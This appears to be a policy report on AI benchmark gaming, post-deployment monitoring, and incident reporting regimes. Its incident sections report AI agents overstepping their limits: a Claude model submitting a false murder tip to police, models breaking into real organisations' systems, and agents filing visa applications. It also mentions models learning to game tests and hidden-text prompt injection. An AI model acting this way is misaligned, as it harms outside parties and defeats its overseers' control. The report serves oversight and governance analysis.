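*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser and co-authors, Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) describes how, once a measure becomes a target, people work to improve the measure and it gradually stops tracking what it was meant to track. Volkswagen, for example, wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how its cars ran during them. AI developers could do something similar on purpose, but Gasser and co-authors think the risk goes further, because a model may learn to do well on tests without being told to. Better tests would then help only for a time.

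An ordinary test run does not change a model's weights. For a model to adapt to an evaluation, its developer has to train it again or choose between versions, and the developer can do neither effectively for a test whose questions and scores it has never seen. The claim that nothing stands between an evaluation and a model's adaptation to it is therefore overstated. Such adaptation is most serious for public benchmarks on which companies compete.

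A test can also become too easy without anyone gaming it. UK AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Harder tests solve that problem, but they don't help much if developers train for each new one. When scores rise sharply, an agency needs to find out whether models have become more capable or developers have trained for the test.

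Gasser and co-authors want agencies to make such checks routine. In a standing review, agencies would look for sudden perfect scores, similar scores among leading models, contaminated training data, and test gains that do not appear in real use. They also recommend using several separate measures instead of a single score, and several evaluators with different incentives. CAISI's single scale illustrates the need for separate measures. DeepSeek's model scored 96% on two of the three mathematics tests and 97% on the other, close to the leading American models, but only 32% in cybersecurity.

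The most concrete proposal from Gasser and co-authors is a sunset clause, under which a benchmark lapses unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. Retiring a test interrupts the record of progress, though an agency could soften this by running the old and new tests side by side for a while. Showing that a benchmark is still valid also requires evidence of how models behave after release, which Gasser and co-authors point out is still scarce.

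## Monitoring systems in use

Evidence about how AI systems behave after release has to come from monitoring them in use, and the methods for doing so are still immature. In March 2026, NIST published AI 800-4, a study by Rao and colleagues that describes in detail and sorts the problems with monitoring that practitioners and researchers reported. It does not set a standard or give a procedure that an office could follow to monitor its own system.

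### NIST's map of the problems

The CAISI team began with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories from them, with some help from three commercial language models. It then held its three workshops online in April and May 2025, for 33 federal specialists, 26 invited outside experts and 157 people from a consortium that NIST runs. Participants commented on the draft, and the team followed up citations and suggestions until it had 87 papers. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The review stopped at June 2025, so it probably leaves out much of the research on AI agents.

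The result was six categories of monitoring. The examples below apply them to the invented benefits office, where an AI system recommends a decision on each claim and a caseworker confirms or overrides it.

| Category | Question | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Are its recommendations as accurate as when the office bought it? |
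| Operational | Is the service consistent? | How many minutes a month is it unavailable? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Do caseworkers understand why it recommends a refusal? |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Can hidden text in an uploaded document make it recommend approval? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Does the office keep to the model developer's terms of use? |
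| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do wrongly refused claimants fall into debt? |

Practitioners seemed to know what they wanted to measure for functionality and asked how to measure it, but they were less sure what to measure for compliance.

The team also found five groups of obstacles that affect every category. Trusted methods and tools are scarce. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, whether anyone had assessed commercial monitoring products, and how an organisation should respond when it spotted something unusual. Useful measures also vary by use, so a supplier cannot easily build one tool for everybody.

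Most deployers lack access to a model's training data, which makes this problem worse. In one exercise that the study cites, several teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective, and the team without that access failed.

The pace of change is a third obstacle. A vendor may add AI features to a product before its customers have worked out how to monitor them, and human reviewers struggle to keep up as use grows. Incentives and organisational culture can also discourage monitoring. Customers may not want to pay for it, and one workshop participant complained that field studies could wait months for approval even when they were exempt from the rules on research with human subjects. Monitoring also requires money, computing power and skilled staff. Workshop remarks cannot establish which of these obstacles matters most, but it is possible to calculate the cost of checking a system's decisions.

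### Three kinds of data

Visibility is poor partly because different companies hold different information. In 2024, Stein and colleagues proposed that governments collect and link three kinds of data.

Model integration and usage data show which applications and industries rely on a model, and how heavily. The model's host usually holds this data. A government could ask hosts for the volume of requests by industry or region, or for minutes of downtime, much as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority monitors whether payment services stay available. It could then learn, for example, that most of the country's courts depend on the same model and that a single fault might affect all of them.

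Payment data offer a precedent for collecting data about AI. Britain's statistics office continuously receives anonymised data from credit card providers and makes them available for economic research. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) said that governments did not yet have the power to obtain comparable data about AI. Competition authorities could request some of it, mostly when examining mergers. Britain's mandatory business surveys might be a model for a broader power.

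Application usage data show what people do with a product. The application's developer usually holds these data, which include the purpose of a request, such as screening a CV or asking for medical advice, and whether the application lets the model use tools such as a web browser. A government could ask developers for totals by purpose. It could also fund researchers to collect anonymised chat logs from people who agree to share them. However, those people may not be typical, and they may write differently because they know someone will read their chats.

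The purpose of a request is also harder to record than a card payment, which comes with an amount and a merchant. A person or program has to decide whether a question about back pain and sick leave is medical or legal.

Impact and incident data cover harms, near misses and wider effects on society. No single company holds all of this data, because deployers know about some harms and the people affected know about others. A government would have to combine incident reports with surveys and official statistics. AI companies do have figures on misuse, such as the number of refused requests and closed accounts. As with dangerous test results, a duty to report these figures might tempt a company to look less hard for misuse.

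Linking the three kinds of data helps to establish causes. Suppose hosts' figures show that recruiters across an industry depend on one model, and application developers' figures show that the recruiters use it to rank CVs. If surveys then find that applicants with certain names are rejected more often, the government knows which model to test, which the surveys alone would not have shown.

Stein and colleagues are encouraged by the record of other industries, but that record is mixed. Transport accident investigations have sharply reduced deaths only in high-income countries. Incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow.

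### Logs and drift

A deployer can begin monitoring without waiting for a government scheme. Monitoring relies mainly on logs, the records that software keeps of what it did. In the benefits office, a useful log entry would contain the claim number, the model version, the recommendation, the caseworker's decision and the time of each step.

These details may be spread across computers run by the office, the software company and the model host. Rao and colleagues list such fragmented logging as a barrier to operational monitoring. The office could reduce the problem by attaching the same case number to every record of a claim and by requiring access to the companies' logs in its contracts.

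With good logs, the office can look for drift. One form is data drift, in which the incoming cases no longer resemble those on which the office tested the system. To detect it, the office compares the mix of recent claims with the mix in a reference period. A common measure from credit scoring is the population stability index. If e is the share of claims of a given type in the reference period and a is its share now, the index adds up the following quantity over all types:

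(a − e) × ln(a / e)

The index is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose self-employed people made 10% of claims when the office tested the system and now make 25%. The index is then about 0.16 (0.137 for the self-employed and 0.027 for everyone else). By a common rule of thumb, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 deserves a closer look.

This check takes little work because nobody has to know the right answer to any claim. For the same reason, it cannot show whether the system has become less accurate. The system may handle self-employed claims well, and it may also start to fail while the claims look the same. If parliament lowers the income limit, for instance, a form that used to justify approval may now justify refusal.

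One workshop participant asked how acting quickly on monitoring results affects the measurement of drift. If the office adjusts the system every few weeks, a steady error rate may hide a series of faults and fixes. The office should therefore log each adjustment so that analysts can compare the periods before and after it.

### The cost of knowing the right answer

To measure accuracy, the benefits office needs correct answers to compare with its decisions. Rao and colleagues cite research on digital health that describes such answers as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" once a system is in use.

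Suppose 4% of the office's final decisions were wrong when it introduced the system, and the office wants to know if the rate rises to 6%. With 10,000 claims a month, that would mean 600 wrong decisions instead of 400. The office draws a random sample of claims and has experienced caseworkers decide them again. The caseworkers don't see the system's recommendation or the original decision, since either could sway them.

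The office accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one, the number of claims it needs is

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The value 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms in a one-sided test, which is used because the office is only looking for a rise. The value 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of detection. For a rise from 4% to 6%, n is about 680. The caseworkers would expect to find about 27 errors in the sample at the old rate and about 41 at the new one.

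If each claim takes 45 minutes, the check takes 510 hours, or more than three caseworkers' full-time work for a month. Smaller changes require far more claims to detect, about 2,560 for a rise from 4% to 5%. These figures apply only if the office knows the old error rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from a sample, it needs about 1,470 claims from each period to detect the rise to 6%.

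Repeating the check every month increases the risk of false alarms. Even if the error rate never changes, an office that accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each month has about a 46% chance of at least one in a year. The office can respond to a first alarm by re-deciding more claims before it changes anything.

Other signals are easier to collect, but none of them measures the error rate. Logs record how often caseworkers override the system, but a caseworker can be wrong to override it or wrong to agree. Appeals arrive late and, like complaints, miss wrongful approvals. A second AI model could easily judge every decision, but it may make the same mistakes as the first, and the office would still need people to decide cases again to find out how far to trust it.

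Even experienced caseworkers sometimes disagree. If two of them would decide 3 claims in 100 differently, part of a measured 4% error rate may reflect unclear rules. The office should have two people decide some claims separately to find out how often this happens.

A sensible plan would combine continuous monitoring for drift with more laborious checks. Each month, the office could re-decide a modest random sample of claims and add more claims of any type that has changed. It would then have to weight the results so that the extra claims did not distort the overall error rate.

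### Field studies and agents

Logs contain only what someone decided to record. In a field study, researchers watch people use a system at work, so they can notice problems that the logs miss. A researcher in a benefits office might find that caseworkers retype unclear documents before the system reads them, which would make the system look better at reading documents than it is.

A system can also behave differently from one place to another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its Claude model run a small vending machine in an office. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into steep discounts. Months later, Anthropic tried again with improved models and a second agent as "CEO", and got much better results in its own offices. At the headquarters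 of the *Wall Street Journal*, however, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

These trials show why good results in one office are weak evidence about another, especially when users have a reason to exploit the system. They are anecdotes, though, and do not give a failure rate. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators' current intermittent oversight is badly suited to agents, which act over long periods with little supervision.

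Agents also act on other organisations' websites, where the deployer's logs may not record what they do. Stein and colleagues want governments to support agent identifiers, labels that show when an agent is acting and which developer is accountable for it. If claimants began using agents to fill in the benefits office's forms, the office could use identifiers to trace a sudden run of identical mistakes to one product.

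The standards for identifiers are still immature. One proposal that Rao and colleagues cite would give agents their own credentials by extending OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets a person give one online service limited access to another without sharing a password. Websites could then turn away agents without credentials, but an agent that passed as a person might still get through. Labels embedded in the output are weaker, because users can easily remove watermarks from AI-generated text.

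Identifiers can also threaten privacy. Even if an agent's identifier contains nothing about the user, an outsider may be able to work out who the user is from the times and details of the agent's actions.

### Privacy and detail

More detailed records of how people use AI systems are more useful for monitoring but reveal more about those people. Removing names helps only partly, because in a small town a claimant's age, illness and number of children may be enough to identify her. One study of chatbot conversations found that software for detecting personal details can miss sensitive material, such as sexually explicit stories.

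Anthropic developed Clio, a tool that summarises how people use its Claude models, to get around part of this problem. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, compares it to Google Trends, which shows patterns in web searches without showing who made them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes its main privacy steps:

- A language model extracts key facts from each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
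- The system groups similar conversations and summarises each group.
- It drops groups with few conversations or users. The cut-off might be 50 conversations.
- A language model grades each summary for privacy, from 1 if it contains details such as names to 5 if it contains only general information.

Analysts can then see, without reading anyone's appeal, that many people want help with benefit appeals. But *CLIOPATRA* studies how to extract private information from such summaries, so treating these steps as a guarantee of privacy would be unwise.

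A higher minimum group size protects privacy better but can hide faults that affect few people. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong advice to 30 widows with foreign pensions. With a minimum of 50, their conversations either disappear or end up in a broader group such as "pension questions", where nobody would notice the fault. With a minimum of 5, the fault might be visible, but details about individual widows might be too.

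Clio also cannot establish why someone made a request, and its results may not apply to other companies' products, which have different users. Conversations show little about what happened afterwards. A government that relied on published results from Clio would see only what Anthropic chose to release.

Governments could ask for the conversations themselves, but Stein and Dunlop warn that scanning people's chats limits political freedom. They note arguments for restricting usage monitoring to businesses that deploy autonomous agents or operate in high-risk industries, which seems a sensible boundary. A state that read private conversations with chatbots would learn things people never meant to tell it, whereas a benefits office that re-decides a sample of claims learns little new, because it already holds the claimants' forms.

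### The European Union's monitoring duty

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. A provider is broadly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. High-risk systems include some AI in regulated products, such as machinery, and systems for certain sensitive uses, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

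If the invented benefits office were in the EU, the software company would therefore have to monitor the system, while the office would hold most of the evidence about whether decisions were right. Article 72 lets providers use data from deployers. It requires monitoring to be proportionate to the risks but doesn't set a number of decisions to check. A provider might argue that complaints and drift alarms were enough, and a regulator who wanted 680 claims decided again would have to justify the request.

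The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were originally due to apply by August 2027 at the latest. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Omnibus attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

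The delay may not cover all monitoring. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists Article 72 and the duty to report serious incidents as applying from 2 August 2026 to providers of some high-risk systems in regulated products. On that reading, a manufacturer would have to monitor a system before the other high-risk requirements apply to it, so it would be unclear what standard to monitor it against. The benefits system is not part of a regulated product, so its provider probably has until December 2027.

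The European Commission's 2025 Omnibus proposal also sought to remove the requirement for a harmonised monitoring plan, according to the Council of the EU. Providers could then fit their plans to their products more easily, but regulators would find it harder to compare results across providers.

The Omnibus makes it easier to monitor for discrimination. A benefits office needs data on ethnicity to find out whether its errors affect one ethnic group more than others, but EU law tightly restricts the use of such data. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases, to use it to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends that permission to deployers, under the same safeguards, so the office could check its own decisions.

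## Reporting and investigating AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke its limits, and a near miss is an event that almost became one. An organisation may discover such events through its own monitoring, but others can rarely learn from them until it reports them. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes incident reporting as a formal notice to a government authority. Information sharing is a less formal, continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments. Incident response means containing an event and repairing the damage.

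### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic was testing the model by having it make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One was a police page that asked the public for information about the murder, and the model filled in the form, claiming to have seen someone in the area who matched the description. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators.

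Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. In July the company had begun to review transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and did during tests. It started with cybersecurity tests and reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

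The company then widened the search to include less serious events and tests in which models were supposed to use the internet. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that this review found most of the cases it disclosed in October. The company therefore probably discovered the tip through the review rather than through an alert at the time.

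Automated monitors miss many incidents in ordinary services too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### Control incidents and near misses

A company that finds an event has to decide what kind it was, because that determines whom to tell. The US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026, a week after the police tip became public. The practices cover incidents that occur while companies train or test AI agents. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", or SI, which is the US administration's term.

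The central term in the practices is "SI control incident". According to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, this occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that fell short of an incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

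A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, while a control incident is caused by an AI system, so one event can be both. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and what the agencies would now call a control incident for OpenAI. A control incident need not involve a break-in. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or writes to outsiders without permission may also have caused one.

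"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains. Suppose a claimant hid text in a document telling a benefits office's agent to approve her claim. If the agent obeyed, the agencies would treat the approval as instructed, and the event would be an attack on the system, not mainly a control incident. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of a security company, calls this exclusion a blind spot. The distinction helps investigators, because an agent that strangers can hijack needs different remedies from one that breaks its limits unprompted, but it is of little use to an organisation that has just lost data to either.

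NIST staff had defined AI incidents more broadly in May. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) divides them into attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction. The second category includes cases in which the AI system stayed within its operator's limits, such as when a model helps a criminal with a weapon or gives false information.

The police tip fits the definition of a control incident fairly well, but someone could dispute this. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from buying things, opening or logging in to accounts, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but they did not rule out sending forms. The tip therefore broke an explicit rule only if a false statement to the police counts as "destructive", though it surely broke an implicit one. A company might also argue that a message caught by a spam filter was not significant. That argument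 matters less because the agencies want to hear about near misses as well as incidents.

Near misses are more common than accidents in most fields, and they can reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an accident shows what failed once, while near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly. According to Sidhu and colleagues, mature high-risk industries have widely adopted systems for collecting reports of near misses, but AI does not.

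### Notice to an authority

The law requires far fewer reports than the October practices encourage. The main regimes differ as follows.

| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authority | Set by each member state |
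| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None under the code; for breach of the Act's underlying duty, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
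| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | For large developers, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident, defined as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
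| US practices of October 2026 | A control incident or near miss | None | NIST's testing centre (now called CAISSI) and the NSA | None |

Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not count. The duty to report serious incidents applies to few systems so far because of the Omnibus delay.

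California defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury resulting from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. New York adopted the same definition after dropping an earlier version that required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

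The police tip would probably not trigger any of the four binding or semi-binding regimes in the table. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed and the model was not trying to evade its developer. Anthropic still reported it to the police and the White House. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that companies must disclose incidents immediately, but TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* points out that its statement set out no penalties.

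The October practices are more detailed about what a company should report, and to whom. A company should first meet its legal duties, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. It should then volunteer information about control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA, concentrating on what the agent did without permission and why, not just which computers it got into. The company should also notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including systems it only passed through to reach its target, and share timelines and transcripts with the people handling the incident there. Where appropriate, it should publish details "as early as feasible". Other practices cover limiting what agents can reach, stopping them and restarting them safely.

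TechRadar's article objects that this guidance is for AI developers, even though about half of the incidents they disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party. The practices don't tell a police department how to protect its own website, but the duty to notify affected parties would help the department if companies followed it promptly.

### Three delays

Three delays can pass before the public learns of an incident: from the event to its detection, from detection to notification, and from notification to publication. For the false tip to the Philadelphia police, these lasted 72, 9 and 2 days. Anthropic notified the department on 7 October, and the department went public on 9 October, shortly before Anthropic's own report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The department called the delay in detecting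 and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Legal deadlines would have applied only to the nine days after the incident was noticed, because they start when the company discovers the incident or becomes aware of it. If the tip had been a critical safety incident, Anthropic would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's 72-hour one. Neither deadline would have shortened the 72 days before anyone noticed. A company that seldom examines its transcripts can meet every reporting deadline and still leave a victim uninformed for months, so companies need a duty to monitor as well as a duty to report.

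Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company traced the attack to its agents on 20 July. It announced this the next day. Fuller accounts did not appear until 26 August, when METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. Hugging Face knew about the break-in without being told, but until OpenAI came forward it lacked the most useful information about the intruder, which was where it came from.

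Reporting took much longer in the Australian case. An OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency, and OpenAI apologised in September. CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026) calls it the first known instance of an AI agent exploiting a government website. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. That figure combines the first two delays. If OpenAI took most of that time to notice the breach, it needed better monitoring, but if it noticed early and waited to tell anyone, it needed a reporting deadline.

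Sources disagree about when Anthropic's models submitted most of their visa applications. The models submitted 20 incomplete applications through a public State Department form, one in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them. Hoefer writes that a model used the real form after a practice copy failed to load. Anthropic discovered this batch of incidents in late September, told the State Department on 8 October and published its report the next day. PJ Media dates the 19 applications to August 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them to August 2026. They went unnoticed for more than a year if PJ Media is right, or for one to two months if HuffPost Greece is. A standard report with a field for each date would resolve the disagreement.

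Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's draft form asks for an incident's start date, end date and date of detection without defining them. The end date could be the day a company fixed its system or the day the harm stopped.

### Evidence and causes

An investigator often cannot reproduce an AI incident by running the system again, because the same system can give different outputs under similar conditions. Records from the time of the incident may therefore be the only evidence of what happened. The difficulty of reproducing incidents was raised at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026 that had more than 400 participants, according to ExecutiveGov.

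Under the October practices, companies should therefore keep the model's weights, the test environment and the network logs, as far as an investigation needs them. They should also keep a record of actions that the agent attempted and the system refused, which can show whether the agent came across a single weakness by chance or had spent hours looking for one. Logs should include the time of each step and resist tampering, since the agent under investigation may have had access to them. If a company uses AI models to help analyse the evidence, it should have people verify the key facts and cross-check the analysis with models from a different family.

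A deployer may not have this evidence, because its suppliers hold some of the logs. Participants in the NIST workshop wanted contracts to include clauses on incident notices, audit rights and preserving evidence. Keeping more records also means keeping more personal data, and the National Law Review article advises companies to reconcile record-keeping with privacy before an incident happens.

Root-cause analysis then works backwards from the event. One method, fault-tree analysis, asks which conditions had to hold together for the event to occur. The police tip required at least four:

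- the model had access to the live internet
- the random selection included a page with a form that real people read
- the instructions did not forbid sending forms
- nothing checked the model's action before it took effect

Removing any one of these would have prevented the tip. Anthropic removed the first, and HuffPost Greece reports that the company cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. That is a sensible stopgap, but it doesn't explain why a model would make up a witness statement. Anthropic's explanation, which PJ Media quotes from CBS News, is that Claude appeared to be producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

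An AI incident can have causes in both the model and its set-up. Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework for investigating agent incidents that covers system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as the tools an agent could use, and cognitive errors such as misreading a request. The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July had more than one of these kinds of cause. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the instructions described it as an offline simulation. A later analysis by Anthropic also found that the models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. If a company fixed only the network connection, both tendencies would remain and could cause harm after another configuration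 error.

Companies have an interest in which explanation is accepted, because a wrong network setting sounds less alarming than a reckless model. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate independently and gave it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks. Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 that would create a five-member federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks. The board would have no regulatory role, which may make witnesses more willing to talk to it.

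NIST is also revising its general guidance on incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a plan with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The October practices already include a useful test, in which a company can replay the recorded incident before restarting to see whether the new controls would have caught it.

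### Confidentiality and disclosure

Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may state what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, all of which would help someone suing or prosecuting the company. The National Law Review article therefore suggests that companies have lawyers direct investigations and after-action reports where appropriate, to preserve legal protection against having to hand them over. This is ordinary legal advice, but as more companies follow it, fewer frank reports will reach other developers.

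Supporters of confidentiality want to change that incentive. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends extending reporting regimes to near misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports, according to Hoefer. In the United States, pilots can already report safety problems to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if pilots report them within ten days. California has adopted part of this approach by exempting critical safety incident reports from public records requests, and it protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

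The Frontier Model Forum, which represents companies that would have to file the reports, warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis and against information-sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger reporting duties. The second warning is reasonable despite that interest, since an engineer may hesitate to alert a competitor to a flaw if doing so starts a reporting deadline. The first is easier to address because an authority can accept a short notice within days and the analysis later. The European Commission intends to do this with its draft form, which leaves definitive root causes to the final report.

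Private exchange among companies also has weaknesses. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement through the Forum under which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It found the details of how they use the agreement unclear, so outsiders cannot tell how often the companies share warnings, if at all.

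Public disclosure lets researchers check a company's account and possible victims examine their own systems. It also protects against an authority that does nothing about a bad report. Yet victims do not always want publicity. Anthropic's October report did not name the organisations involved, at the request of some of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The Philadelphia police preferred to go public themselves.

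Treating parts of a report differently would resolve much of this conflict. The affected organisation should always hear promptly what happened to it, and the public should get the basic facts and dates of any incident that reached an outside party. The internal analysis can stay confidential, while the authority publishes patterns across many cases. Legal protection is easiest to justify for near misses, because nobody has been harmed, so nobody loses a claim. When someone has been harmed, the law could stop a regulator from punishing a company for reporting the incident without excusing it for the harm.

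### Public databases

Most of what outsiders know about AI incidents comes from public databases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that scans reputable news sources for reports of AI-related harm. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to one of several kinds of actual harm. The AI Incident Database also includes "near harm", and an allegation is enough for an event to be listed. Members of the public can submit reports, and a leaderboard encourages them to send more.

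The two databases can therefore treat the same event differently. The police tip, for example, fits the AI Incident Database's definition more easily than the OECD's. The AI Incident Database also offers several classification schemes, on the view that reasonable people may classify an incident differently. Nobody has applied any of these schemes to every entry.

Both databases depend heavily on press coverage, so they tend to miss small, common failures. If the error rate at the invented benefits office rose from 4% to 6%, the rise would probably not appear in either. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in 2024 that the British government needed a reporting process so that it would no longer have to learn about new AI harms from the news.

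*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examines 480 cases from the AI Incident Database. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits revealed 95% of them, and the organisations' own monitoring revealed 5%. These figures cover only incidents that became public, so they cannot show how organisations usually discover their failures. In the cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues mention, automated monitors caught most incidents, few of which would be newsworthy.

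Mumtaz and colleagues also looked for signs that organisations had followed the rules, and found no evidence of a formal report for 82.9% of the incidents to which they considered Article 73 applicable. These organisations did not necessarily break the law, because the cases date from 2020 to 2026, mostly before the duty applied to anyone, and a company can report to an authority without journalists hearing of it.

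They rated 87.5% of internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the EU's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the others. This is their most striking result, but it is even weaker, because how an organisation detected an incident was one of their two criteria for compliance. Their method therefore produces part of the gap by itself.

Comparing two databases can give a rough idea of how much both miss. Suppose one lists 60 incidents in a country, the other lists 50, and 20 appear in both. The second database has found a third of the first one's incidents. If the two search independently, its 50 incidents should also be about a third of the true total, which would then be about 150. The general formula is

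N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the two counts and m is the overlap. Databases that read the same newspapers do not search independently. They tend to find the same incidents and miss the same ones, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

### Why a rise in reports can mislead

A minister who sees incident reports rise by half may conclude that AI has become more dangerous. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

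reports = use × incident rate × share reported

The number of incident reports can rise while the incident rate falls. Suppose people use a system a million times in a year, one use in 1,000 leads to an incident, and people report 10% of incidents. That gives 1,000 incidents and 100 reports. The next year, use doubles to two million, the share reported rises to 15%, and people file 150 reports. That means there were again 1,000 incidents, so the rate has halved to one in 2,000 uses.

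The conclusion depends heavily on the share of incidents reported, which is usually the least certain of the three figures. If that share had stayed at 10%, the same 150 reports would mean 1,500 incidents and a rate only 25% lower than before. If it had fallen to 5%, they would mean 3,000 incidents and a rate 50% higher than before.

The disclosures of 2026 show how quickly this share can change. TechRadar counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and its author's own tally is more than 80. Anthropic made some of the July to October disclosures because it started searching old transcripts in July. They are poor evidence that its models had become less reliable that summer, and not searching would make a company look safer.

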